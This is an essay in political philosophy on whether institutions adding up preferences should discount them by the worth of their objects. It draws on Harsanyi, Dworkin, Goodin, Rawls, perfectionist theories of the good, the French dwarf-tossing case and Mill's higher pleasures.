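# Perfectionist arguments for discounting preferences by their worth

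## What it means to filter preferences by their worth

Perfectionism is the view that some ways of living are objectively better than others and that institutions may promote them. The first claim alone is called perfectionist ethics, and a person can accept it while wanting the state not to promote any way of living. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), Steven Wall counts Aristotle, Aquinas, Spinoza, Marx and T. H. Green among the perfectionists who tied the human good to the development of human nature. Other writers list goods, such as friendship and knowledge, without appealing to human nature. On either approach, people's desire for a thing or enjoyment of it is not what makes it good.

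The political half of perfectionism is the more contested one. *Perfectionism* (Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, 2022) gives the usual understanding of it, which is that the state may, or should, promote valuable conceptions of the good life and discourage worthless or bad ones. If some of the things people want have no worth, it is not obvious why an institution that has to add up many people's preferences should count the preferences for those things in full, or at all. A worth filter is a rule that removes or discounts preferences whose objects are judged to have little or no value.

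### Adding up what people want

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, whether or not the option is good for them. Aggregation is the combining of many people's preferences into one collective ranking or decision. The simplest method is to add. For each option x, the institution works out

W = Σ w(x)·u(x)

where the sum runs over the people affected, u(x) is how much a person wants the option, and w(x) is the weight the institution gives that want. The option with the highest W wins. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary utilitarian sum, in which only the strength of wants and the number of people who have them make a difference.

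Suppose a town of a hundred people has money for one project, either a televised humiliation show or a music school. Sixty people would each gain 2 units from the show only, and the other forty would each gain 2.5 units from the school only. With all weights at 1, the show wins by 120 to 100. It would also win a simple vote, 60 to 40. If the council keeps the school's weight at 1 and lowers the show's to w, the show's total becomes 120w, which is less than 100 when w is below about 0.83. A mild discount is therefore enough to reverse the decision. The council could instead reverse it by keeping the show's weight at 1 and raising the school's above 1.2.

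The choice of units for u can build in a judgement about how to live, even before the weight w is applied. The economist John Harsanyi (1982), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, measured the strength of a desire by the risks a person will run to satisfy it, but comparing one person's units with another's requires a further convention. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, pointed out that such conventions carry moral assumptions. One proposal gives every person's worst possible situation the value 0 and their best the value 1. Other things equal, a society that followed it would score higher by teaching people to have simple desires, since such people need less to come close to their maximum.

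The usual argument for weights other than 1 comes from cases in which the unweighted sum misses something. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, recounts one from Amartya Sen. A poor man gains at a rich man's expense, in one version because the government redistributes wealth and in another because it lets the poor man torture the rich man for pleasure. Sen stipulates that each man's utility is the same in both versions, so anyone who thinks the torture is worse has to consider the source of the satisfaction as well as its amount.

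### Four grounds for a lower weight

A council member who wants to give less weight to viewers' preference for the show could argue that the viewers are misinformed, that their preference is hostile to others, that they themselves disown it, or that the show lacks worth. Only discounting the preference for the last reason is a worth filter, though in practice people conflate these reasons.

Some preferences may rest on misinformation. The viewers may believe the contestants are actors, for example, when the producers have in fact deceived the contestants. Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which their behaviour reveals, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He held that social utility should count only the true ones. Strictly, this corrects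 u and leaves w unchanged, because the council replaces each viewer's 2 with the strength of preference that viewer would have after learning the facts. If eleven of the sixty would lose all interest, the show's total falls to 98 and the school wins, although no one has judged the show's worth.

The political theorist Álvaro de Vita, in *Individual preferences and social justice*, suspects that this correction lets in the paternalism Harsanyi meant to keep out, because an official can always claim that people's true preferences match the official's own. The danger is real when the correction extends to a person's whole state of mind, but smaller when it concerns a plain matter of fact, because the council can then tell the viewers how the show is made and ask whether they still want it.

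Hostile preferences, by contrast, may persist even when a person is fully informed. Harsanyi recognised this and excluded "clearly antisocial preferences", naming sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even where they are a person's true preferences. He argued that utilitarian duties rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another out of malice. Harsanyi wrote that the malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but that part of his personality is excluded from it. Courts sometimes reason in a similar way. In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), which Chang cites, the US Supreme Court held that a state could not deny a divorced mother custody of her child because she had married a man of a different race. Prejudice in the surrounding society was real, but the Court refused to give it legal effect.

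Ronald Dworkin drew the line elsewhere, between personal preferences, for one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, and external preferences, for their assignment to other people. A white applicant to a segregated law school may favour segregation because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. Dworkin thought a defensible utilitarianism would count only personal preferences. Counting external ones as well, he argued, is "double counting", since a person's chances then depend on how much other people respect them or their way of life as well as on the competing demands for resources. H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving external preferences out is undercounting, and denies equal concern to those who hold them. Chang partly sides with Hart, arguing that to call it double counting is to assume that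 external preferences should not have counted. Dworkin later said that the phrase was meant "to summarize the argument, not to make it". His argument was that a utilitarian who weighs everyone equally cannot stay neutral towards a preference, such as a Nazi's, that some people's wants should count for less.

Dworkin's test is poorly suited to anyone who objects to the show as worthless. A viewer who just likes watching it has a personal preference, which counts in full. The test excludes external preferences, such as those of a neighbour who wants the show off the air because she finds it shameful, or a childless resident who wants the music school for other people's children. Filtering this way could easily widen the show's lead.

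The third reason for a lower weight is that viewers may disown their preference. Many smokers would rather not want cigarettes. The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), argued that their failed attempts to stop are better evidence of what they prefer than their continued purchases of tobacco. If some of the sixty watch the show every week and wish they had no taste for it, an institution that ignores the taste is following their preference about their own preferences. Goodin conceded that if preferences differ only in strength, nobody has a reason to favour a weak wish to be rid of a taste over the strong taste itself. Justifying that choice requires a further claim about people's self-respect, or about the difference between what people value and what moves them.

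Suppose instead that the contestants are well-paid volunteers, and that the viewers know exactly how the show is made, bear nobody ill will and are content with their taste. If a council still sets the weight below 1, its only remaining reason can be that the show adds nothing of value to its viewers' lives or degrades them. That reason requires a theory of what makes an object worthless or degrading. Viewers differ in how informed, hostile or regretful they are, so discounting on those grounds would require the council to examine each person's preference. When it discounts for worth, the council can apply one weight to all sixty viewers, because worth belongs to the object.

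Harsanyi accepted correcting preferences for error and excluding malicious ones, but he would not filter them by their worth. His principle of preference autonomy makes a person's own wants the ultimate criterion of what is good for that person. He rejected the view of G. E. Moore, who measured utility by "mental states of intrinsic worth" such as those involved in philosophy, art and friendship. Harsanyi objected that people in fact pursue other things as well, that it is hard to see how one could prove they should not, and that the criteria for picking out the worthy states are very unclear.

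### Laundering preferences, and where it runs out

Goodin calls cleaning up preferences before adding them "laundering", and he made the fullest case for doing it without appealing to worth. The usual liberal remedy for nasty preferences is a set of rights. In his terms, rights are an output filter, which rules out certain options whatever the total, while laundering is an input filter, which keeps certain preferences out of the total. The two can lead to different results. If the council rules out the humiliation show, viewers' taste for cruelty will still count when it chooses among the remaining options. The council would also overlook harmless reasons for wanting the show, such as the jobs it brings.

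Goodin's main argument for input filters concerns dignity. If a state counts the wish to degrade someone as a claim on public decisions, it disrespects that person, even if it then uses a right to block the result. The state should therefore take no official notice of such motives. His practical proposal is modest. Legislatures already restrict how members may speak of one another, and he would extend that courtesy to citizens and groups of citizens. He admitted that racist measures could still pass and that the gain would be largely symbolic, so the proposal would do little to change which option wins.

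Goodin offered five justifications for laundering preferences, all of which he thought were based on people's preferences themselves or on the process of adding them up. People's choices may not reflect what they want. They may agree to drop their meddlesome preferences if others do the same. They may have explicit preferences about their own preferences, or implicit ones that follow from other things they want. The fifth justification, which he borrowed from Harsanyi, is that a procedure based on sympathy for people cannot consistently satisfy cruel preferences. These justifications correspond fairly well to error, hostility and disowning, and none of them depends on the worth of what people prefer.

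The argument from implicit preferences comes closest to the case of the show. Goodin reasoned that a sadist enjoys humiliating a man only because a man has a dignity that a dog lacks. The sadist's pleasure therefore depends on society continuing to recognise human dignity. Goodin concluded that the sadist implicitly prefers this recognition, and that public policy should serve that more central preference. The argument applies to the show, since its contestants must have some standing to lose. But it seems to establish less than Goodin needs, because a viewer could want the law to uphold everybody's dignity in general and still want an exception for the show.

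Goodin also observed that people launder their own preferences when they decide things together. Anthropologists found that people in Thai village meetings voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, and that community-oriented values became more important as the deliberation went on. Some of the sixty viewers might likewise vote for the school at a town meeting and still watch television at home. Which of their preferences the council counts depends partly on where it asks them.

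Goodin allowed that one might want to launder preferences more thoroughly than internal justifications permit, and would then have to fall back on "ideal-regarding principles". The term comes from Barry's *Political Argument* (1965), which distinguished these from want-regarding principles. In Rawls's restatement, only the overall amount of want-satisfaction and its distribution among persons count under a want-regarding principle. Any principle under which something further counts is ideal-regarding. Jeremy Bentham expressed the want-regarding attitude when he remarked that pushpin, a children's game, is as good as poetry if it gives equal pleasure.

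A worth filter is ideal-regarding, but so are many non-perfectionist principles. Rawls classed his own theory as ideal-regarding because it gives no value to satisfying desires that conflict with justice, yet he rejected perfectionism as a political principle. Barry's distinction therefore does not settle the dispute. Someone who discounts the wish to own slaves considers more than the amount of satisfaction, but may still refuse to rank music above a game show.

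### Excluding, discounting and declining to support

Excluding a preference means giving it zero weight, while discounting it means giving it a weight between zero and one. A discounted preference can still prevail if enough people hold it. At a weight of 0.5, the show beats the school again once it has more than 100 viewers, and at 0.1 once it has more than 500. Chang applies the same point to a far graver case, a majority's desire to be rid of a persecuted minority. If a theory only discounts that desire, persecution will raise the total when the majority is large enough, so he holds that the exclusion must be complete. The argument for complete exclusion is much less compelling when a preference is only worthless. It implies that the council should spend nothing on the show even when it has no other use for the money, and that the mild amusement of a million people counts for nothing.

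Declining to support something differs from both discounting the preference for it and banning it. A council can count every want in full, leave the show legal and still refuse to pay for it. It may not need a view about the show's worth to do so. Rawls held that the state may not subsidise opera or universities on the ground that they are intrinsically valuable, at the expense of people who get no compensating benefit, though citizens may agree to tax themselves for such purposes. A council that followed him could not favour the music school because of its worth either. A perfectionist council would fund the school because it considers the school worthwhile, and would refuse to fund the show because it considers the show worthless.

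This sort of selectivity violates neutrality, the principle that the state should not favour one disputed conception of the good life over another. Some versions of the principle restrict what the state may aim at, and others restrict how it may justify what it does. The arguments for them rest largely on respect for persons and reasonable disagreement. In De Vita's example, an official has one basket of goods to give to one of two people in similar circumstances, one of whom drinks. Under neutrality, the official may not choose the sober person on the ground that temperance is better than drunkenness.

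Paternalism means acting for a person's own good because one distrusts their judgement about it. A worth filter can be paternalistic but need not be. The council may be trying to improve the viewers, or it may simply think the money would do more good elsewhere. Goodin accepted that his own laundering of preferences was paternalistic, but argued that disregarding a person's demand is gentler than forcing them to act against their will.

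Coercion is the use of force or the threat of a penalty to make people do something or refrain from it. A ban on the show is coercive. A subsidy for the school threatens no viewer, but the state funds it with taxes collected under threat. Wall (2017), in *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, considers a usage on which "noncoercive" state perfectionism would mean only the indirectly coercive kind. A default is what happens unless the person affected chooses otherwise. The town's channel might play a concert at eight o'clock and let anyone who would rather see the humiliation show select it. That arrangement can rest on a judgement of worth without threatening a penalty, though how much freedom it leaves depends on how easily a viewer can find the other programme.

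## What could make a preference worthless or degrading

A council that discounts the preference for the humiliation show solely because of its worth should explain to the viewers what it means by worth. A preference is worthless if its object adds nothing of value to the life of the person who has it. It is degrading if, in the judgement of whoever applies the term, its object lowers the standing or character of the person who has it or of others. A preference can be worthless without being degrading, or degrading without being worthless, as when a degrading job brings a man things he badly needs.

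The standard example of a worthless preference comes from Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, he imagined an intelligent man who can earn his living by solving mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. Rawls thought such a man unlikely, because people generally enjoy using their developed abilities, and enjoy it more as those abilities grow. He allowed that the man might be neurotic, but concluded that if he can enjoy nothing else and nobody can change him, counting grass is good for him. Perfectionists use the same example to argue the opposite, because they find it hard to believe that the man's life goes well even if he counts as much grass as he wants.

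### Developing human nature

Human-nature perfectionism holds that a life is better the further it develops human nature. Thomas Hurka, in *Perfectionism* (1993), identified human nature with the properties essential to humans as living things, which include a body, a capacity to form beliefs and a capacity to act on intentions. Beliefs and aims are worth more when they are general and organise many others, as a law of physics explains countless facts and a plan to raise a child governs thousands of smaller acts. Von Kriegstein (2024), in *Perfection and Success*, describes one theory of this family as aiming to derive claims about well-being from a description of human nature and a single normative principle. He adds that Hurka would object to the term "well-being", because Hurka distrusts the whole idea of what is "good for" a person. A council that followed Hurka would claim that the show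 makes for less excellent lives, but not that it leaves the viewers worse off.

The grass-counter scores low on this measure, but above zero. He sustains an intention for years, and his beliefs about lawns are true and exact. But those beliefs explain nothing beyond the lawn, and the intention governs little beyond counting the next blade. His talent for mathematics counts further against him. Wall argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that if perfection means developing one's nature, a person of extraordinary potential who settles for modest development has fallen short.

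The same reasoning counts against harmless pastimes. On Hurka's version, everyone should pursue the greatest development of all human beings at all times, so an evening of solitaire is a failing unless it restores energy for something better. The account has the opposite problem with degrading preferences. The producers of the humiliation show plan far ahead and judge people shrewdly, so their work may exercise practical reason to a high degree. If only the degree of development matters, it is unclear why their work should count for less.

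*Prudential Perfectionism* revises the view but keeps the idea that the good for any creature is to flourish as the kind of creature it is. This idea explains why frisky play suits a cat and success at projects suits its owner. The paper argues that the relevant kind for a person is "valuer" instead of "human", which may avoid some old difficulties about human nature. But counting grass then seems better for the grass-counter, since he values counting and succeeds at it, so the revised view would help a council less in identifying worthless preferences.

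### Naming the goods directly

According to objective-list theory, some things are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. John Finnis (1980) listed life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. James Griffin (1986) included accomplishment, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations. Derek Parfit (1984) suggested that some things are also bad for a person, such as losing one's dignity and enjoying sadistic pleasure. Richard Arneson once equated welfare with satisfied preferences, but he adopted an objective list in the late 1990s, partly because preferences can rest on false beliefs or on adjustment to bad circumstances. In *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction*, he asks which life is best for the person living it, as distinct from which life is morally best.

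Counting grass is on none of these lists, but the grass-counter enjoys it, and enjoyment is on Griffin's. Parfit suggested that the best thing for a person may be to engage in a worthwhile activity and also want or enjoy it, and that neither part has much value without the other. On this view, the grass-counter has enjoyment but no worthwhile activity. Forcing him into an orchestra he hated would only replace the enjoyment with a worthwhile activity.

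Harmless pastimes fare better under list theories than under Hurka's theory. Finnis counts play as a basic good. Wall thinks it plausible that a successful life requires only a threshold amount of goods such as friendship and knowledge. If so, a person who has reached the threshold can spend her evenings on solitaire without losing anything that matters much. But solitaire may then be worthless in a life that contains nothing else and acceptable in a full one. A council that adds up single preferences doesn't know what else each viewer's life contains, which makes it harder to defend giving all sixty viewers' preferences the same weight.

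A list of good and bad things can handle degrading preferences by including degradation among the bad things. Critics object that this is too easy, because a theorist can list anything. Without an account of what qualifies something for the list, an official could declare game shows bad simply by adding them.

Sher (1997), in *Beyond Neutrality*, tried to supply that account. He begins with goods that few people would deny, including knowledge, excelling at what one does, the virtues and close, loving relationships. He holds that these goods are irreducibly different but all get their value from broad capacities that all humans share. He identifies the important capacities by their goals. Nearly everyone tries to understand the world, to act for good reasons and to make contact with other people, and hardly anyone could stop trying. Each good on the list consists in success at one of these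 goals, as knowledge is success in trying to understand. Value therefore has a basis in what people pursue, although no individual can make something valuable just by wanting it.

The weak point in Sher's argument is the inference that goals are worth achieving because people can hardly escape them. People can hardly stop comparing themselves with their neighbours, yet few would call outranking them a good. Sher would need some test besides inescapability to exclude that goal.

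If Sher's explanation works, it helps with all three cases. The grass-counter achieves a little understanding and carries out a plan. If he counts grass to avoid other people, he is also failing at a goal that he cannot entirely give up, so his life goes badly by a standard partly his own. Solitaire barely helps or hinders such goals. The humiliation show turns contact between people into an occasion for contempt, which may explain why it could be bad for viewers as well as contestants. On Sher's theory, though, as on Hurka's and most of the lists, the grass-counter still gets a small amount of good, which supports discounting his preference but not excluding it.

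### The dwarf-tossing case

A harder problem arises when someone has good reasons for wanting to do what others find degrading. *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002), a decision of the UN Human Rights Committee, describes one such dispute. In July 1991 Wackenheim, a young Frenchman with dwarfism, began performing for the company Fun-Productions. He wore protective gear while customers at discotheques threw him a short distance onto an air bed. That October the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge banned a show at a local club, and the mayor of Aix-en-Provence soon banned another. Wackenheim challenged both bans and won. The Versailles tribunal found no threat of disorder and held that even an affront to dignity could not justify a ban without special local circumstances. The Marseille tribunal found no affront to dignity at all.

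The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, reversed both judgments. In *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge* (1995) it held that respect for human dignity is part of the public order that mayors protect. It also held that a show in which spectators use a disabled person as a missile violates dignity by its very object. A mayor may therefore ban the show anywhere, even if the performer is safe and "lends himself willingly and for reward to this activity". In Morsang-sur-Orge's (2025) programme for a week of talks on dignity, the mayor and two law professors credit the ruling with first making dignity part of public order.

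The judges did not base their decision on the show's lack of worth. Throwing a sandbag is also fairly pointless, but nobody would have banned it. Patrick Frydman, the independent member who advised the court, gave fuller reasoning in *L'atteinte à la dignité de la personne humaine* (1995). He argued that the show was wrong because it treated a person as an object, and did so because of his disability. He thought that erotic or pornographic shows, however indelicate, would probably not count as this kind of wrong. In *Commune d'Arcueil* (1997), the Conseil d'État held that, without special local circumstances, the alleged immorality of some messaging services could not justify a town's ban on all advertising for them. The town had also invoked dignity but offered nothing to support the claim.

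The ruling did not rest on ordinary harm either. Frydman noted that Wackenheim had suitable protection, that spectators ran little risk because the French record for a throw was 3.30 metres, and that a few indignant protests did not amount to disorder. He also appealed to a wider harm, the humiliation of a whole community, and reported that the national association of people of short stature had condemned the shows. This humiliation could be a strong ground for the ruling if the shows make the public treat other short people worse. But Frydman cited protests as evidence, and the judges did not mention this harm in their reasons.

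The remaining ground is dignity, understood as a standing that a person cannot waive. Frydman compared Wackenheim's consent to that of a victim who submits to violence, which does not excuse the attacker. Wackenheim replied that dignity consists in having a job, and that France had no work for people with dwarfism. *"Dwarf Tossing", Human Dignity and Individual Agency* describes a deep tension here between human rights based on dignity and those based on agency.

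The Human Rights Committee ruled Wackenheim's complaints about liberty and private life inadmissible, and decided only whether the ban discriminated against him. It held that the ban had an objective basis, since spectators could throw only people with dwarfism, and that France had shown the ban was necessary for public order, which involves considerations of dignity. The Committee acknowledged that similar grounds might justify banning other activities that France permitted, but did not think this made the ban discriminatory.

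A worth filter would have to deal with two preferences here, the customers' and Wackenheim's. The customers wanted to throw a disabled man. If they enjoyed their contempt for him, Harsanyi's rule against malice already excludes their preference. Frydman believed that the contempt was there, though mostly unconscious. Wackenheim wanted the job, which can be described narrowly as flying through a discotheque or more widely as 20,000 francs a month, a place in a troupe and an end to solitude and unemployment. Friendship and accomplishment are on most lists of goods, so the weight a council gives his preference depends on how widely it describes the job, and neither Hurka's theory nor a list settles that. The wider description also includes what he lost through the ban, since Fun-Productions gave up the shows after the ruling and he was left without work.

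### Many goods, and some worthless options

Someone can call an option worthless without believing that there is a single best way of life. Value pluralists hold that there are several distinct goods, and many add that no common measure ranks them. A life devoted to friendship and a life devoted to understanding may both be excellent, with neither better than the other, but other lives can still rank below both. A person may be unable to rank the violin against chemistry and still place each above counting blades of grass. A council could therefore give every worthwhile option a weight of 1, without deciding whether some worthwhile pleasures are higher than others, and lower the weight only for options that realise none of the goods to any real degree.

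Pluralism does make such options harder to identify, because each further good on the list is another way an unpromising pastime may have some worth. If the show's viewers watch it together every week and talk about it afterwards, for example, it may help their friendships.

Giving a preference low weight is also compatible with equal concern for the person who has it. Some perfectionists did rank persons. A view that Wall traces to Nietzsche gives absolute weight to the excellence of a Socrates or a Goethe and none to the rest of humanity. A worth filter instead assigns weight to the option, whoever wants it. Each viewer has other preferences that the council counts in full, and may in time lose the taste for humiliation. Wall says that people are not stuck with the ideas of the good they currently hold.

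Martha Nussbaum replies that some doctrines are so central to people's search for meaning that a government puts adherents at a disadvantage when it denigrates them. Her point applies more naturally to a religion than to a taste in television, but it has some force for the grass-counter, who wants only to count grass and would have no say if that preference had zero weight. In Wackenheim's case, the judgement was officially about a show, but it depended on who was performing. The French government argued that the indignity stemmed specifically from the physical characteristics of people with dwarfism, and that throwing people of ordinary size would raise a very different question.

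### Who can tell, and how?

All of this assumes that someone can tell which options have worth. Sher treats scepticism about the good as one of the main grounds for state neutrality, and the French case gives sceptics some support. The Marseille tribunal and the Conseil d'État disagreed about whether the same kind of show offended dignity. Frydman thought that each person could answer the question only from personal conviction, and conceded that such convictions change. He supposed that a century before the ruling, erotic shows shocked people more than fairground exhibitions of people with deformities did, and that the reverse had since become true. In 1924 his own court had let a mayor ban a boxing match as brutal and contrary to "moral hygiene". He relied on future courts to keep the concept of dignity narrow. According to the textbook *L'essentiel du droit administratif général*, the Conseil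 d'État cited dignity among its reasons for stopping a comedy show in 2014, and the order was controversial.

Some sceptics hold that there are no truths about worth. If they doubt all values, they also undermine the usual case for neutrality, which appeals to respect and fairness. If they doubt only claims about the good life, they have to explain why there are truths about justice but not about the good life, since people dispute both.

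A more modest sceptic grants that there are such truths but asks how we can find them. Sher thought the most effective answer was to give the kind of argument that sceptics say nobody can give, and he meant his theory of shared capacities to be one. He could also point to existing agreement, since few people deny the value of knowledge or loving relationships. People disagree sharply about promiscuity, civic participation and living in harmony with nature, so a cautious council might act only on what nearly everyone accepts.

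However, people who agree about what is good can still disagree about what is worthless. Everyone in the town may value friendship and knowledge but disagree about whether the show contributes to either. To justify a weight of zero, the council would need to establish that the show realises none of the accepted goods for any of its viewers.

The council could instead act on partial confidence. Suppose it thinks there is a probability p that the show is worthless and deserves a weight of 0, and would otherwise give it a weight of 1. The show's expected total is then 120(1 − p), which falls below the school's 100 once p exceeds one sixth, a very low threshold for overruling a majority. But the council should also consider the probability q that the school is worthless. The school then wins only if 100(1 − q) exceeds 120(1 − p), so the show stays ahead if the council doubts both equally. The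 council therefore needs grounds for being more confident in the school than in the show, not just a general suspicion that people's tastes are poor. Whether officials are competent to judge that is a further question.

### What lay people think

Ordinary people's judgements are one check on those of officials and philosophers. In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues (2024) treat these judgements as data for a theory of well-being, but not as decisive. They warn that an objectivist who dismisses what ordinary people think may describe a good that no one cares about.

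In the first experiment, 1,253 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk each read one story about a man called Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a soccer player. The stories varied his happiness, his achievement or whether he had wanted that career, and held the other two fixed. Participants rated how well his life went for him from 1 to 7.

| What the story varied | Low | Neutral | High |
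|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| Achievement | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |
| Satisfaction of his preference | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |

Happiness made the largest difference, but greater achievement also raised the rating by 1.3 points. The achievement stories described Richard as very happy and indifferent to recognition, so the increase is some evidence that people think success is good for a person apart from what he feels or wants.

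The second experiment, with 1,128 participants, set happiness against the other two factors. On average, participants rated people who were happy without having what they wanted at 5.57, and people who were happy but unsuccessful at 5.02. They rated successful but unhappy people at 3.89, and unhappy people who had what they wanted at 3.71. Bronsteen and colleagues conclude that lay people hold a pluralist view in which happiness matters most. This would still count as perfectionism for Sher, who applies the term to any view on which some value does not depend on desires, choices or enjoyments. Professional philosophers lean further towards objective goods. In a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers (2020), which let respondents accept more than one theory, 53 per cent accepted objective-list theory, 19 per cent desire satisfaction and 13 per cent hedonism.

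These experiments give only limited support to a worth filter. The objective good in the first experiment was professional success, and none of its stories described someone happily absorbed in a pointless activity. Even when Richard achieved little, participants rated his happy life at 5.42, well above the middle of the scale. If they would judge a happy grass-counter similarly, they would have little sympathy for giving his preference no weight.

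Degrading preferences may call for a measure other than well-being. In *The Folk Concept of the Good Life* (2024), Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron gave participants stories about people who wronged members of an outside group in socially accepted ways. A large majority were much less willing to say that someone of bad character had a good life, but bad character did not affect their judgements of happiness or well-being. Many people might likewise think less of a life spent enjoying the humiliation show and still deny that the viewer is any worse off.

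## Mill's higher pleasures and the weighting of preferences by quality

A council that doubts its own judgement of worth could ask people who know both the humiliation show and good music which is the better pleasure. John Stuart Mill proposed a test of this kind in *Utilitarianism* (1863). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* recounts that he grew up in the tradition of Philosophical Radicalism, which Bentham had made famous. Mill accepted that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends. Bentham's remark about pushpin and poetry implies that equal amounts of pleasure have equal value, whatever their source, and critics thought such a doctrine "worthy only of swine".

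Earlier utilitarians had mostly argued that mental pleasures are better than bodily ones because they last longer, are safer and cost less. Mill agreed, but these advantages depend on circumstances. If pushpin were as lasting, safe and cheap as poetry, the argument would give no reason to prefer poetry. He therefore also claimed that some kinds of pleasure are more valuable than others as pleasures, so that quality counts as well as quantity.

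### The test of competent judges

Mill's judges are people who have experienced both of the pleasures being compared. They must also be equally capable of appreciating and enjoying both, so a man who was bored at the only concert he attended does not qualify, and neither does a musician who cannot see what anyone enjoys in a game show. The judges must set aside any feeling of moral obligation to prefer one of the two.

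Mill begins with two pleasures, but his evidence concerns whole ways of living, so it is less clear which of these his judges are comparing. He says no intelligent person would consent to become a fool, even if persuaded that the fool is better satisfied with his lot. That may be true, but a person who would refuse to become a fool can still prefer an evening of television to a string quartet. Beaumont (2021) names both objects of comparison in his title, *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*. The difference matters for the council's choice between a show and a school, because nobody in the town is choosing between two whole lives.

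For Mill, if all or almost all judges who have experienced both pleasures decidedly prefer one, it is the more desirable. If they prefer it even though it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other "which their nature is capable of", it is superior in quality. Where the judges differ, the majority decides. Mill thought there could be no appeal from their verdict, because the fool and the pig know only their own side of the question. He added that people have no other way to compare quantities either, such as the acuteness of two pains. Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, likewise reads Mill as holding that only experienced assessors can measure either quality or quantity.

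It is uncertain whether the judges' preference makes a pleasure better or is only evidence that the pleasure is better. If it makes the pleasure better, pushpin would become better than poetry as soon as enough judges came to prefer it. If it is only evidence, the judges could all be wrong, and someone could reasonably ask what they are detecting.

### Can the judges be trusted?

People who know both kinds of pleasure often choose the lower. Mill attributed some of these choices to temptation, as when people damage their health while knowing that health is the greater good. Others start out with enthusiasm for everything noble and later sink into indolence. Mill thought these people had already lost the capacity for the higher pleasures and so did not freely choose the lower ones. He compared this capacity to a tender plant that dies without nourishment.

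This reply protects the test by disqualifying judges who disagree, which is fair only if something besides their choice shows that they have lost the capacity for higher pleasures. A violinist who still plays with obvious delight when friends visit, but spends most evenings watching the humiliation show, seems competent, and her choice counts against Mill. He doubted whether anyone equally susceptible to both kinds of pleasure had ever "knowingly and calmly preferred the lower", but he offered no evidence. His majority rule does not help much either, because a preference for music among 51 of 100 judges is a poor basis for saying that no amount of television could make up for losing it.

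Experience may also change the judge. The years of practice that teach someone to follow a quartet may also make game shows tedious to her, so her ranking may partly reflect her training. If capacities die without exercise, the capacity for simple amusements presumably can too. One could restrict the panel to people who still enjoy both, but they usually want some of each, and which they want more on a given evening depends on what they have had lately. Their preferences are hard to express as a fixed ranking of two kinds of pleasure.

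Many critics have also suspected that the judges are applying an ideal other than pleasure. Mill explained their refusal to live as satisfied fools by a "sense of dignity", which he thought all human beings have to some degree. Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, held that every comparison of pleasures by quality must be a comparison by quantity. If he was right, the judges prefer music because it gives them more pleasure, and quality is not a separate reason for their preference. But if they prefer music even though it gives them less pleasure, something besides pleasure is influencing them.

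Mill could answer that dignity is an essential part of the happiness of those who feel it strongly, and that his critics confuse happiness with contentment. In another reply, Roger Crisp suggested that for Mill the degree of a pleasure depends on its quality as well as its quantity. Either answer makes the theory consistent, but does so by widening "pleasure" to cover much of what people value about how they live. Makris, in *Perfectionism in Two Liberalisms*, accepts this consequence and reads Mill as a perfectionist with a comprehensive conception of the good. A council could also accept it, but then it could no longer tell the viewers that its weights come only from what people enjoy.

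### A weight of ten, or no exchange at all

Even if the judges' verdict is sound, the council still has to express it as a weight. With a weight of 10, one unit of a higher pleasure counts as much as ten units of a lower one, so eleven units of the lower outweigh it. Jonathan Riley, who has written in defence of Mill, objects that a fixed rate of exchange treats higher quality as merely a larger quantity. He instead treats the higher pleasure as infinitely better.

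Lexical priority has a similar effect. The council compares the options by their higher pleasures first and considers the lower ones only to break a tie. Since exact ties are rare, lower pleasures would hardly ever affect a decision. One child's slight progress on the recorder would take priority over the humiliation show no matter how many people watched it, whereas under a finite weight the show could still win with enough viewers.

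Mill is often read as giving higher pleasures lexical priority, but his words are compatible with a finite weight. If ten units of a lower pleasure would match a higher one, but a person could enjoy at most nine in her whole life, she would refuse to give up the higher pleasure for any quantity of the lower that her nature allows. Beaumont accepts that other evidence may support the lexical reading but questions whether the passage itself does.

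Priority is most appealing when applied to a single life. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986), Parfit imagined choosing between a Century of Ecstasy, a hundred years of extremely high quality, and a Drab Eternity, an endless life whose only good things are muzak and potatoes. If each drab day adds the same small amount of value, the eternity's total value must eventually exceed the century's. Parfit believed that the century would still be the better life, and that no amount of muzak and potatoes could be as good for him.

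Parfit then asked whether something similar holds when the good things belong to different people. Simple addition leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. He found this hard to believe partly because the vast population would have lost the best things in life, meaning the best creative activity, aesthetic experience and personal relationships. He found the conclusion less repugnant if each person could have one of these experiences once. He therefore considered the view that losing one of the best things, such as Mozart's music, makes the world worse even if the change brings people a great net benefit.

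### Why priority has to break somewhere

Giving higher pleasures priority over lower ones is hard to defend because quality can vary by small degrees. Suppose there are six grades of music, from Mozart at the top to muzak at the bottom, and three hours of any grade are at least as good as one hour of the grade above. Then one hour of Mozart can be matched by 3 hours of the second grade, 9 of the third, 27 of the fourth, 81 of the fifth or 243 of muzak. Since a finite amount of muzak is enough, Mozart has no priority over it. Anyone who wants to keep the priority must say that at one of the five steps, no amount of the slightly worse music is as good as an hour of the better.

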